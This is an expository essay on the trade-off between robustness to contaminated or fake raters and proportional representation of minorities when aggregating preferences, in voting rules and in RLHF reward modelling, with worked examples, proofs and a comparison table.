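# Breakdown point versus proportional representation in preference aggregation

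## Raters, comparisons, and what robustness and proportionality each promise

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one result. Elections do this with votes, and developers of language models do it with the judgments of people who compare a model's answers. A rater is a person, or an account posing as one, who supplies preferences, and a ballot is everything one rater submits. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when part of the data is bad, offers a guarantee that no small share of raters will move the result much. The guarantee from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, is that every group of raters will have influence matching its size.

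Suppose 100 raters compare two chatbot answers to the same question. Eighty prefer answer A and twenty prefer answer B. The twenty may be a real community, such as members of a religion the question touches on. They may also be twenty accounts run by one operator who wants B to win. In that case the twenty are attackers, meaning raters whose ballots someone has chosen in order to steer the result. An attacker's ballot can therefore be anything. The twenty ballots can be identical in both cases.

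### From ballots to a result

A rater may rank all the answers, score each one, or compare two at a time and say only which is better. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that preference learning for AI systems mostly uses pairwise comparisons because full rankings over many answers are expensive to collect.

The profile is the distribution of ballots that the rule receives, meaning the share of raters who cast each possible ballot. In the example it is 0.8 for "A over B" and 0.2 for "B over A". A profile of rankings determines the share of raters who prefer one answer to the other in every pair, but those shares do not determine the profile. If half the raters rank three answers a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a, then every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b. Yet a is the favourite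 of half the raters in the first profile and of none in the second.

The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn comparisons into scores. It assigns each answer i a number r_i, and the probability that a rater prefers i to j is exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)). Fitting the model means finding the numbers that make the observed comparisons most likely. If 80 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the fitted difference r_A − r_B is ln 4, or about 1.39. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of training language models on human judgments, fits one reward model of this kind to all raters' pooled comparisons, then trains the language model to earn a high reward.

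A rule may return a single winner, a ranking of all the answers, a lottery that assigns each answer a probability, or a committee of several answers. If 80 raters prefer A and 20 prefer B, majority rule returns A. The proportional lottery gives each answer a probability equal to the share of raters who rank it first, so it returns A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Social choice theorists also call it random dictatorship, because drawing one rater at random and returning that rater's favourite has the same effect.

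### What an attacker can change

Statisticians use "contamination" to mean bad data that is already in the sample when they receive it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from a shift in the world after the estimate is in use, which calls for quite different methods.

The contamination share, ε, is the fraction of the data that may be arbitrary, and its value depends on whether it counts raters or comparisons. If 20 of 100 raters file 40 comparisons each and the other 80 file 10 each, those 20 are 20 percent of the raters but supply 800 of the 1,600 comparisons, which is half.

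Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, set out the main models of what an attacker can do. Under replacement, the attacker swaps a share ε of the honest ballots for others. Under addition, a model that goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964, all the honest ballots stay and the attacker mixes in new ones, so the rule receives (1 − ε) parts of the honest profile and ε parts of whatever the attacker likes. Under removal, the attacker can only delete ballots. In a fourth model, the attacker can change the label on a data point but not the data point itself. For pairwise comparisons, this would mean controlling the verdict but not which pair comes up.

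Replacement is the stronger of the two main attack models. Suppose honest ballots split 80/20 for A over B, and an attacker who wants B to win controls a fraction ε = 0.2 of the final pool. The attacker can raise B's share to 40 percent by replacing ballots for A, but only to 36 percent by adding ballots, because all the honest ballots for A remain. With 100 honest ballots, the attacker can tie A and B by replacing 30 of them or by adding 60 from new accounts, which make up 37.5 percent of the enlarged pool of 160.

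Total variation distance measures the share of ballots that must be replaced to turn one profile into another. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in each possible ballot's share. Between 80/20 and 60/40, the distance is half of 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.2, so a fifth of the ballots must be replaced. Addition with share ε also stays within distance ε of the honest profile, so a guarantee that holds for every profile within that distance covers both replacement and addition.

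Blanc and Valiant prove that reading the other ballots before filling in their own helps an attacker less than it seems. Any procedure that withstands an attacker who must commit in advance can be made to withstand, up to a small error, one who has seen every ballot, by collecting a larger sample and running the procedure on a random part of it. The larger sample can be very large, but its size is polynomial (their bound grows with the fourth power of the original sample size). This is some justification for describing attacks as a distance between profiles, without modeling the attacker's knowledge.

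### The breakdown point, and why votes need more than that

The breakdown point is the smallest share of contaminated data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. The numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a mean and median of 4. If an attacker changes the 6 to 1,000, the mean jumps to 202.8 but the median is still 4. A larger number would move the mean even further, without limit. An attacker who controls two of the five numbers can shift the median, but never outside the range from 2 to 6, because it must lie between the smallest and largest of the three honest numbers. An attacker who controls three can put the median anywhere.

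*Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines the breakdown point as the smallest share of corrupted data that can break an estimate, so the mean of five numbers has breakdown point 1/5 and the median 3/5. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) instead uses the largest share that an estimate can withstand, which gives 0 for the mean and 2/5 for the median. In large samples, both definitions give values close to zero for the mean and close to one half for the median.

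One half is also the highest possible breakdown point for any estimate that shifts by the same amount as the data when a constant is added to every number. Davies and Gather illustrate this with a sample of six in which three of the numbers are the other three shifted by λ, so the sample gives no way to tell which three are the originals. Estimates without this property can easily reach a breakdown point of 1. An estimate that ignores the data does so, as does any estimate confined in advance to a known range.

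Defining breakdown as infinite displacement is poorly suited to voting, because the result of a vote always lies in a bounded range. At worst, a lottery moves all its probability from one answer to another, or a ranking is reversed. The usual measure of distance between rankings, the Kendall tau distance, is the fraction of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order, so it never exceeds 1. Under this definition, no voting rule ever breaks down, not even one that a single rater controls.

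Aubin, Gannaz and colleagues (2021) face this problem in *Deepest Voting*, where ballots grade each candidate between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that the outcome cannot be unbounded, but they still list breakdown points (1/2 for rules based on the median grade, 1/n with n voters for rules based on the mean) and treat a high value as a sign that a rule is hard to manipulate. That is reasonable for extreme grades on an unbounded scale, but it can be wrong on a bounded one. If 51 raters grade an answer 1 and 49 grade it 0, two raters changing from 1 to 0 move the median from 1 to 0 but the mean only from 0.51 to 0.49.

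What a bounded result needs is a measure that covers every size of displacement. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, use the breakdown function. For a rule T, a profile p and a distance δ, it is

ε*(δ) = the smallest ε for which some profile q, within total variation distance ε of p, moves the result from T(p) to a T(q) at least δ away.

Strictly, the breakdown function ε*(δ) is an infimum, so an exact tie counts as the threshold. The old breakdown point is the special case of an infinite δ. Suppose 80 raters prefer A and 20 prefer B, and count two different winners as a distance of 1 apart. Majority rule then has a breakdown function of 0.3 at every δ up to 1, because replacing less than 30 percent of the ballots cannot change the winner and replacing slightly more can. For the proportional lottery, with the distance between two lotteries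 measured by total variation, ε*(δ) equals δ up to 0.8. An attacker can move the lottery by 0.1 by replacing 10 percent of the ballots, which is less than any change requires under majority rule, but must replace 80 percent to take away all of A's probability. No single value of δ would therefore give a fair comparison of the two rules. The same applies to rankings. Goibert and colleagues find that under Kemeny's rule, which returns the ranking with the smallest average Kendall tau distance to the ballots, a slight change in the output can require replacing very few ballots while a large change requires replacing many.

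The breakdown function is defined for a single profile, so majority rule looks much worse at 51/49 than at 80/20. Sensitivity, written b(ε), removes this dependence by measuring the furthest the result can move, over all possible profiles, when a share ε of the ballots can be replaced. For the proportional lottery, b(ε) equals ε. For majority rule among 100 raters, it is already 1 when ε covers a ballot or two, since some profile is close enough to a tie. Kim and colleagues criticize RLHF for the same sensitivity, since a tiny shift in preferences between two nearly tied answers flips the trained system from always giving one answer to always giving the other.

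### Anonymity, unanimity, the Condorcet winner and proportionality

A rule that ignored every ballot would be perfectly robust by all of these measures, so robustness is useful only alongside other properties.

Anonymity means that the result depends only on which ballots the raters cast, not on who cast them. (For graded ballots, Aubin and colleagues call this property universality.) In the running example, an anonymous rule uses only the 80/20 profile, regardless of who the twenty are.

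Unanimity means that if every rater puts the same answer first, the rule returns that answer. This is enough to exclude the rule that ignores every ballot. A stronger version, Pareto efficiency, applies to pairs of answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives a case in which every voter ranks candidate B above candidate D. This is a good reason for D not to win, though it doesn't settle whether B should.

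A Condorcet winner is an answer that more than half the raters prefer to each other answer in head-to-head comparisons. In the example it is A. With three or more answers, there may not be one. If equal thirds of the raters rank the answers a, b, c, then b, c, a, then c, a, b, majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Even when a Condorcet winner exists, a reasonable rule may not choose it. If 60 raters rank the answers a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a, the Condorcet winner is a, but the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, picks b by 140 points to 120. Kim and colleagues show that RLHF, without the penalty that usually keeps the trained model close to its starting point, picks the Borda winner.

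Proportionality means that a group's guaranteed influence on the result grows with its share of the raters. What counts as influence depends on the kind of result.

For a lottery, proportionality concerns the probability each answer receives. Kim and colleagues require that an answer ranked first by a share w of the raters receive a probability of at least αw, where 0 < α ≤ 1 and α may vary with the profile. In the example, B must receive at least 0.2α. At α = 1, only the proportional lottery meets the requirement, because the shares add up to 1. The requirement depends only on first choices, so it guarantees an answer no probability for being a rater's second choice.

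Unlike a single winner, a ranking can be divided between groups of raters, pair by pair. Suppose the raters form two groups, and everyone within a group submits the same ranking. A proportional ranking agrees with each group on a share of the disputed pairs equal to the group's share of the raters, as nearly as whole pairs allow. For example, if 80 raters rank five answers a, b, c, d, e and 20 rank them in reverse, the groups disagree on all ten pairs. The ranking b, a, d, c, e is proportional because it agrees with the larger group on eight pairs and with the smaller group on two.

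When raters elect a committee, a group's influence is the number of seats it gets. The rule sets a quota, and if all members of a group of that size share a favourite, that favourite must be on the committee. With 100 raters and five seats, a natural quota is 100/5 = 20, which the supporters of B just reach.

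## Why a limit on any small share of raters is a limit on every group that small

Sensitivity, b(ε), depends only on how many ballots change. Any cap on it therefore limits a community that makes up 20 percent of raters exactly as much as an operator who runs 20 percent of the accounts.

### The group as part of a mixture

Let a group make up a share ε of the raters. Write G for the profile of the group's own ballots, M for the profile of everyone else's, and P for the profile that the rule receives:

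P = (1 − ε)M + εG

Subtracting M from both sides gives P − M = ε(G − M), so the total variation distance between P and M is ε times the distance between G and M. The distance between any two profiles is at most 1, so P and M are at most ε apart, and the result at P lies within b(ε) of the result at M. M is the profile the rule would have received if the group had not taken part, so b(ε) limits how much the group can change the result by taking part.

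Proportionality requires it to make some difference. Let r(ε) be the movement that a proportionality requirement demands for some group of share ε. A rule can meet the requirement only if

b(ε) ≥ r(ε)

In the running example, M is the profile of the eighty who prefer A and G is the profile of the twenty who prefer B. Without the twenty, unanimity would give A a probability of 1. With them, the requirement of Kim and colleagues gives B a probability of at least 0.2α, so r(0.2) is 0.2α, and at α = 1 the rule must have b(0.2) ≥ 0.2. Rankings and committees give the same number. In the proportional ranking of five answers, the twenty reverse two of the ten pairs in the ranking the eighty alone would have produced, a distance of 0.2. On a committee of five, they take one place, which is a share of 0.2.

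A developer who promises that no 20 percent of raters can move a lottery by more than 0.05 also promises, perhaps without noticing, that a community of 20 percent facing a united majority will get its favourite at most one time in twenty.

The inequality runs in one direction only. Proportionality requires high sensitivity, but a very sensitive rule can still give minorities nothing. Near a tie, a few votes can reverse the result under majority rule, yet the twenty get nothing from it. A sensitive rule can also give a small group everything. In the discussion published with Davies and Gather's paper, the statistician David Tyler simulates a sample in which 80 percent of the points come from a standard normal distribution and 20 percent cluster tightly around 5. An estimator that returns the peak of a finely smoothed density lands on the 20 percent because those points are so close together.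 With coarser smoothing, it lands near the centre of the 80 percent.

### Two stories with the same ballots

The mixture proof compares two profiles. A second argument holds the profile fixed and compares two explanations of it.

Suppose a rule receives 80 ballots for A and 20 for B, and that the right result is the proportional lottery if the 20 come from a real community. That lottery gives B a probability of 0.2. If the 20 come from fake accounts, the right result is the one the 80 real raters would have got without them, which gives B a probability of 0. These two results are r = 0.2 apart. An anonymous rule receives the same profile in both cases, so it returns the same result T. By the triangle inequality, the distances from T to the two right results add up to at least r, so at least one of them is r/2 or more. The best compromise gives B a probability of 0.1, which is wrong by 0.1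 in both cases.

Collecting more ballots of the same kind does not help. With ten million raters split 80/20, the two explanations still fit equally well and the unavoidable error is still 0.1. Randomizing does not help either, because the lottery itself is the result being judged. The argument does require the right result to differ between the two explanations. Someone who thinks A should win outright whoever the 20% are has r = 0 and faces no dilemma.

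Attackers need not vote for B, and that makes matters slightly worse. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024) uses an exact condition for when contamination can make one true distribution look like another. In terms of ballots, an honest profile M could lie behind the observed profile P, with attackers supplying a share ε of the pool, whenever

P(z) ≥ (1 − ε)M(z) for every possible ballot z

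The attackers' ballots are then the remainder, (P − (1 − ε)M)/ε. With P at 80/20 and ε = 0.2, B's share among the honest raters can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. It is 0.25 if all twenty attackers voted for A, which leaves 60 honest ballots for A and 20 for B. A rule meant to return the honest raters' proportional lottery must give B a single probability, so its worst-case error is at least 0.125.

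This is a simple case of a general result in statistics. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) shows that every estimator's error is at least a constant times the modulus of continuity, which is the largest distance between two possible truths whose honest data lie within total variation ε/(1 − ε) of each other. At ε = 0.2, this total variation limit is 0.25, which equals the width of the range above. Research on distributed learning uses the same kind of argument about machines that send in false updates. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Kaya, 2025) reports a similar effect in trained classifiers, where defences against poisoned examples also removed genuine minority examples.

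### Bounded influence is not zero influence

Despite the trade-off, a rule with a high breakdown point can still take minorities into account, as the median does.

Take a large population whose opinions follow a standard normal distribution, so the median is 0. Now let 10 percent of the raters be people with opinions far to the right. Half of all raters must lie below the new median m, and all of those come from the other 90 percent. So 0.9 × Φ(m) = 0.5, where Φ(m) is the share of a standard normal population below m. This gives Φ(m) ≈ 0.556 and m ≈ 0.14. It makes no difference whether the 10 percent sit at 3 or at 3,000. For a general share ε the shift is

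Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

which is about 0.32 at 20 percent and 0.97 at 40 percent, and grows without limit as ε approaches one half.

Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, call a curve of this kind the maximum bias. They consider that it describes an estimator more accurately than the breakdown point, which only marks where the curve goes to infinity. They also credit Huber's 1964 paper with showing that the median has the smallest maximum bias of any location estimate that shifts with the data. So no other estimate of this kind could remove the 0.14, and an extreme tenth of the population has some pull on even the most robust one.

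The same median can also stay where it is. If a rater who prefers A counts as 0 and a rater who prefers B counts as 1, the median of the eighty alone is 0, and adding the twenty leaves it at 0. The group is twice as large as in the normal population and the breakdown point is the same, but the group has no effect because the other raters' opinions are distributed differently. In the normal population, many raters hold opinions close to the middle, so adding a group on one side moves the median past some of them. In the 80/20 population, the middle rater is deep inside a block of raters who agree.

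The breakdown point guarantees that a group below a certain size can't move the result arbitrarily far. Within that limit, the group could have a good deal of influence or none, so the breakdown point does not determine how a minority fares.

### Why every responsive rule has some sensitivity

A designer might still hope for a rule that no small group can move at all, at any profile. Only a constant rule has this property. Start with 100 raters who all prefer A, and replace 20 ballots at a time with ballots for B. The profiles along the way are 100/0, 80/20, 60/40, 40/60, 20/80 and 0/100. If b(0.2) were zero, the result would stay the same at every step, so it would be the same for a population that unanimously wants A as for one that unanimously wants B. Nothing in this depends on the starting and finishing profiles. Any profile P turns into any other profile Q through the mixtures (1 −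 t)P + tQ, with t rising by at most ε each time, and each step replaces no more than a share ε of the ballots. A rule with zero sensitivity must return one result for all of them. (With a finite number of raters, ε has to cover at least one ballot.)

The same walk gives a number. Unanimity fixes the two ends: A has probability 1 at the start, B has probability 1 at the finish, and these lotteries are a distance of 1 apart. The walk takes ⌈1/ε⌉ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up, and no step moves the result by more than b(ε). So every lottery rule that respects unanimity has

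b(ε) ≥ 1/⌈1/ε⌉

At ε = 0.2 the bound is 0.2. For the proportional lottery, b(ε) = ε, because replacing a share ε of the ballots changes at most a share ε of the first choices. The lottery therefore meets the bound exactly whenever 1/ε is a whole number.

When 1/ε is not a whole number, the bound is slightly lower than ε. At ε = 0.3 the walk takes four steps and the bound is 0.25, which a staircase rule attains. The rule gives B a probability of 0 when nobody prefers B, 0.25 when up to a third do, 0.5 between a third and two thirds, 0.75 from two thirds upward, and 1 when everybody does. Replacing 30 percent of the ballots never changes B's probability by more than 0.25. But a single dissenter among a thousand raters can raise it from 0 to 0.25, so the rule does far worse than the proportional lottery against small attacks.

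The proportional lottery is the only rule that satisfies both unanimity and b(ε) ≤ ε at every ε. Take any profile in which a share w of the raters put A first. Replacing the other ballots with ones that put A first makes A unanimous, so A's probability becomes 1. The replaced ballots are a share 1 − w of the total, so the replacement moves the lottery by at most 1 − w, and A's probability was at least w to begin with. This holds for every answer, and the shares add up to 1, so each answer's probability is exactly its share. Proportionality therefore follows from a robustness requirement, which may surprise anyone who thinks of it as a concession that weakens a rule. The result depends on measuring movement by total variation, which treats all answers as equally far apart. A designer who thinks that moving probability to a dangerous answer is worse than moving it to a dull one would need another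 distance.

### What equivariance does in breakdown theory

Unanimity excludes the constant rule from these derivations, as equivariance does in the theory of breakdown points. An estimate is equivariant if transforming the data transforms the estimate to match. For example, adding 5 to every number adds 5 to the median.

Davies and Gather prove that an equivariant estimate, which transforms along with the data, has a breakdown point of at most (1 − Δ)/2, provided that repeating one of the transformations can move the estimate without limit. Δ is the largest share of the data that such a transformation leaves in place. A shift leaves nothing in place, so Δ is 0 and the bound is one half. Rescaling around a point leaves any data at that point in place, so if 40 percent of the numbers in a sample are identical, an equivariant estimate of the sample's spread can have a breakdown point of at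 most 0.3.

Hannu Oja, another of the discussants, gives a version of the proof for shifts that resembles the two-story argument. Take a sample with an even number of points and make two altered copies, one with the first half moved up by c and the other with the second half moved down by c. The first copy is the second with c added to every point, so an equivariant estimator gives estimates for the two copies that differ by c. By the triangle inequality, at least one of these estimates is c/2 or more from the estimate for the original sample. Each copy alters only half the data, and an attacker can make c as large as they like.

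When no transformation pushes the estimate to infinity, the bound disappears. One of Davies and Gather's examples is logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome. The Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression on which of two answers won. Swapping yes and no reverses the sign of every coefficient. An estimate that is always zero satisfies this symmetry, and no amount of bad data can break it. For two chatbot answers, the equivalent rule ignores the raters and either gives equal scores or tosses a fair coin. This rule treats all raters alike and both answers alike, so requiring equal treatment of the answers can't replace requiring unanimity.

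Tyler points out that the theory leaves open what limits apply when results lie in a bounded space. His example is the direction of greatest spread in a cloud of points, but lotteries and rankings are bounded too. For voting rules, the walk between unanimous profiles avoids this problem because it needs only two profiles whose results must differ and a path of small steps between them, not an infinite distance.

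Oja suggests another definition of breakdown that also works in a bounded space. An estimate is broken when the set of results an attacker could produce by replacing a given share of the data no longer depends on the honest data. The constant rule is then broken from the start, which seems right. Majority rule breaks just past one half, since an attacker with more than half the ballots can choose either winner. The proportional lottery breaks only at 1. Even with 99 percent of the ballots, an attacker who wants B cannot push A's probability below 0.01 if the remaining raters all prefer A. By this definition the lottery is more robust than majority rule, although the difference matters little when an attacker has 99 percent of the ballots.

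### Where majority rule and the lottery put their sensitivity

Replacing a few ballots can reverse the result under majority rule when the vote is nearly tied, but has no effect when it is far from a tie. Under the proportional lottery, replacing a few ballots can shift the probabilities slightly whatever the split. The table compares the two rules' breakdown functions for an 80/20 vote and a closer one, giving the share of ballots an attacker must replace to move each rule's result by a given amount.

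| Ballots for A and B | Movement wanted | Majority rule | Proportional lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | at least 0.1 | 30% | 10% |
| 80/20 | at least 0.5 | 30% | 50% |
| 55/45 | at least 0.1 | 5% | 10% |
| 55/45 | at least 0.5 | 5% | 50% |

If A's share is p, with p above one half, the breakdown function is p − 1/2 for majority rule at every distance up to 1, and δ for the lottery up to δ = p. The two functions are equal at δ = p − 1/2. At 80/20, majority rule is harder to move by less than 0.3, and the lottery is harder to move by more than 0.3. At 55/45, the crossing is at 0.05, so the lottery is harder to move by any amount an attacker would probably care about. Replacing 5 percent of the ballots in the 55/45 case moves the lottery from 0.55/0.45 to an even split. The same change produces a tie under majority rule, and replacing one more ballot changes the winner.

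Averaged over all profiles, an attacker can move the two rules by almost the same amount. Suppose B's share of the ballots is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and an attacker replaces 10 percent of the ballots to help B. Majority rule changes its winner only if B starts between 40 and 50 percent. This happens a tenth of the time and raises B's chance of winning from 0 to 1, so the average increase is 0.1. The lottery raises B's chance by 0.1 unless fewer than 10 percent of the ballots are for A, when the increase is smaller, so its average is 0.095.

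There is a general reason for this. Let f(t) be the probability that a rule gives B when B has a share t of the ballots, with f(1) = 1 for unanimity. The average movement towards B is the average of f(t + ε) minus the average of f(t), with t + ε capped at 1. Everything cancels except at the two ends, which leaves

ε − ∫₀^ε f(t) dt

The integral is small for any rule that gives B little when B has little support. A designer can choose where a rule is sensitive but has almost no control over its total sensitivity.

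So the better choice depends partly on which profiles come up. If most questions split 95/5, majority rule's sensitivity to a few raters rarely matters. If many are close, its winners depend on a handful of raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how fragile real verdicts can be. In two datasets of human feedback, filtering out the raters who answered most inconsistently, with no attacker involved, flipped the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful on 18.6 percent of prompts. That figure is a share of prompts, so it isn't a breakdown value. The result doesn't favour averages either, since the same filtering shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

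### Shares of raters and shares of comparisons

So far, ε has been a share of raters. If it is a share of comparisons instead, a group's share is larger when its members submit more comparisons than the average rater, and smaller when they submit fewer.

Suppose 10 of 100 raters supply 3 comparisons each and the other 90 supply 12 each. The ten supply 30 of the 1,110 comparisons, or 2.7 percent. If the rule pools all comparisons, a limit on the influence of any 3 percent of comparisons also limits the influence of these ten people, though they are a tenth of the raters. A lottery proportional to comparisons would give their favourite a 2.7 percent chance, even if all their comparisons supported it. The mixture proof still applies, with ε = 0.027 in place of 0.1. People who have less time, or who meet fewer questions in their own language, could easily be underrepresented in this way.

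Giving every rater the same total weight restores the 10 percent. Each comparison from the quiet group then weighs 1/3, and each of the others weighs 1/12. This also removes the advantage of filing hundreds of comparisons from a single account. But it makes each account more useful to an attacker, since an account that files one comparison has as much weight as a rater who worked all day. The safer way to count depends on whether an attacker finds it easier to open accounts or to file comparisons.

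An attacker who controls 10 percent of the comparisons can do more damage than one who controls 10 percent of the raters, even when every rater supplies the same number of comparisons. Suppose 100 raters each compare all ten pairs among five answers, giving 1,000 comparisons, 100 for each pair. An attacker who controls ten raters controls ten comparisons per pair and can shift each pair's split by at most 10 percentage points. An attacker who can replace any 100 comparisons can replace all those for one pair and make it unanimous. Goibert and colleagues draw a related distinction by measuring contamination over whole rankings, whereas earlier work limited how far an attacker could change the pairwise shares. A robustness claim for a preference dataset means little unless its author states what the percentage refers to.

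### Accurate estimates have to move as well

Accuracy, like proportionality, is a reason for a rule to respond to small groups. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studies how far an estimate moves when an attacker replaces a share η of the data. It measures the typical movement on samples from an honest population, whereas b(ε) takes the worst case over all profiles. Robust statistics usually measures the distance from the contaminated estimate to the truth, which can hide how stable the estimate is. For the median of n normally distributed points, the usual guarantee allows a single bad point to move the estimate by order 1/√n, but the actual movement is of order 1/n.

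Their main theorem concerns the mean of a normal distribution in d dimensions with unit variance in each. Any estimator whose mean squared error is of the best possible order, d/n, must have a sensitivity of at least the order of

η + √(ηd/n)

at some value of the true mean, once n is large enough.

The η comes from an argument close to the mixture proof. Take two normal populations with means η apart. Their total variation distance is less than η, so one can draw a sample from each so that, with high probability, the two samples differ in fewer than ηn places. An attacker can therefore turn one sample into the other. An accurate estimator must give answers about η apart for the two populations, so the attacker moves it by about that much. When the attacker controls too few points for this to work, Iverson and colleagues compare a fixed shift in a few randomly chosen points with a tiny shift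 in all of them. The two kinds of sample are almost impossible to tell apart, and an accurate estimator must follow the tiny shift because it might be a real change in the population.

The other term arises even when every rater is honest. Any accurate estimator has a variance of at least order d/n across honest samples. If we divide the sample into 1/η blocks and redraw one block at a time from the same population, the Efron–Stein inequality limits the total variance to half the sum, over the blocks, of the expected squared change in the estimate. Since there are 1/η blocks, the average expected squared change must be at least of order ηd/n. Replacing a tenth of an honest panel with other honest people therefore also changes the result.

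If 1 percent of 10,000 data points are replaced, the two terms in one dimension are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants, so the attack matters more than ordinary turnover. The terms are equal at 100 dimensions, and in general the second is larger once d exceeds the number of replaced points. A result by Chen, Ding, Majid and McKelvie yields an estimator that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but it isn't practical to compute. Whether an efficient algorithm can match the bound is an open question.

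Ballots are not normally distributed, so a smaller theorem in the paper is closer to voting. It covers estimates of the share p of a population that would answer yes, made from n yes-or-no answers. If the expected error is at most a constant divided by √n for every p, then at some p an attacker who replaces a share η of the answers can move the estimate by at least a constant times η on average. The proof groups the possible samples by their number of yes answers and moves from low counts to high ones, flipping a batch of answers at each step. This resembles the argument that moves from unanimous A to unanimous B, but it assumes accuracy instead of unanimity. The theorem doesn't apply to majority rule, which doesn't estimate the share. A rule that measures how divided people are, as the proportional lottery does, must have a sensitivity of order η.

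### The alignment trilemma is a different claim

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) propose a similar-sounding trade-off in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, but their definitions measure different things. They argue that no RLHF system can at once be representative of diverse human values, robust to attack and feasible to compute. Their opening example resembles the trade-off discussed here. A laboratory adds more varied raters, finds that the data have become noisier, regularizes harder and so erases the minority's view.

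They call a system ε-representative if the average value people place on it is within ε of the learned reward model's estimate of that average. (Their ε is an error, not a share of raters.) Suppose each rater values a system at 1 if it gives the answer they prefer and at 0 otherwise. A system that always returns A is worth 1 to the eighty and 0 to the twenty, for an average of 0.8. If the reward model also estimates 0.8, the system is perfectly representative by this definition, even though the twenty never get their answer. The definition requires only an accurate estimate of the average and sets no minimum for any group. Their robustness condition also applies to an average, which must stay above a chosen floor under most disturbances.

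Sahoo and colleagues state that the number of operations needed to achieve both high representativeness and high robustness grows like 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context. They call this a proof, but they give the bound without a full derivation, and in their limitations section they refer to "complexity sketches" that may overstate the computation required. The formula also has n in the denominator. If n is the population size, as elsewhere in the paper, the bound falls as the population grows, even though they treat large populations as the hard case.

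Sahoo and colleagues also suggest that a system that is representative and takes little computation cannot be robust, and that corrupting about 5 percent of its annotations is enough to make it collapse. That cannot hold for every system. For one question with a fixed list of answers, the proportional lottery can be computed in a single pass through the ballots, provided they show first choices, which pairwise comparisons may not. The lottery gives each group its share, and replacing 5 percent of the ballots shifts at most 0.05 of its probability. If raters' values lie between 0 and 1, the average value also changes by at most 0.05. Sahoo and colleagues have much larger problems in mind, with many contexts and many possible attacks, and learning what people want across all of them may well take as much computation as they say.

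Their remedy for that difficulty would be better algorithms or more computing power, but neither would help a rule decide whether twenty raters are real or fake when the hundred ballots are the same in both cases.

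## The view that the majority's answer should be protected

Suppose 101 raters each have a 60 percent chance of picking the better of two answers, and their mistakes are independent. Majority rule returns the better answer about 98 percent of the time, while the proportional lottery returns it about 60 percent of the time. The raters who vote for the worse answer have made a mistake by chance and are not a community with its own interest, so giving them a proportional share of the outcome just makes the worse answer more likely.

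The other argument for high-breakdown aggregation is that fake accounts are easy to add, and under a proportional rule each one gives an attacker more influence. Say 100 honest raters all prefer A, and an operator opens 25 accounts that vote for B. Those accounts are 20 percent of the enlarged pool, so the lottery returns B on about 200 of every thousand such questions. Under majority rule the 25 accounts don't change the result, and the operator would need 101 to win.

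The case for protecting the majority's answer assumes that honest raters mostly agree. It requires one right answer, with honest ballots scattered around it and errors independent enough to cancel out. If 60 percent of people share the same misconception, adding more raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

### Kemeny's median ranking

For rankings, the Mallows model formalizes the assumption by positing one true ranking and giving each ballot a probability proportional to φ^k, where k is the number of pairs the ballot orders differently from the true ranking and φ lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying the ballots' probabilities adds their exponents, so the ranking that makes the ballots most likely is the one with the fewest total disagreements. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is the ranking Kemeny's rule returns.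 Kemeny's rule also always puts a Condorcet winner first. Its main practical drawback is that finding the ranking is NP-hard, so the computation can become unmanageable as the number of items grows.

Goibert and colleagues prove bounds on how many ballots an attacker must change to move this ranking. Let D(σ) be the average Kendall tau distance from the ballots to a ranking σ, and let σ* be Kemeny's ranking, where D is smallest. To move the result by at least δ, an attacker must make some ranking σ that far from σ* fit the ballots at least as well as every ranking ν closer to σ*. The attack in their proof takes ballots identical to σ* and reverses them. It gives the upper bound

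ε⁺(δ) = min over σ, max over ν, of [D(σ) − D(ν)] / [d(σ*, σ) − d(σ*, ν)]

provided enough raters submitted σ* for the attacker to reverse. The lower bound compares σ with every other ranking ν, and divides by the most that any ballot could favour ν over σ:

ε⁻(δ) = min over σ, max over ν, of [D(σ) − D(ν)] / d(σ, ν)

With 80 raters preferring A to B and 20 preferring B to A, D is 0.2 for the majority's ranking and 0.8 for its reverse, so both bounds equal 0.6. The breakdown function is 0.3. The formulas give double because they count each replaced ballot twice, once for its removal and once for its substitute. Halving the bounds gives the share of raters replaced.

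The bounds suggest that the median is not very robust. In an example with four items, Goibert and colleagues find that changing less than 5 percent of the distribution can flip at least half of the six pairs. If the double count applies there too, that is less than 2.5 percent of the raters. They also compare medians based on other distances between rankings, and none is the most robust at every δ.

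Under Kemeny's rule, as under majority rule, a few changed ballots can reverse the result when the vote is nearly tied. If 52 raters rank four items a, b, c, d and 48 rank them in reverse, Kemeny's rule returns a, b, c, d. Replacing three of the 52 ballots with the reverse order reverses the whole ranking. If all 100 raters had submitted a, b, c, d, an attacker would have needed to replace more than half of the ballots to do the same.

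### Merging items that are nearly tied

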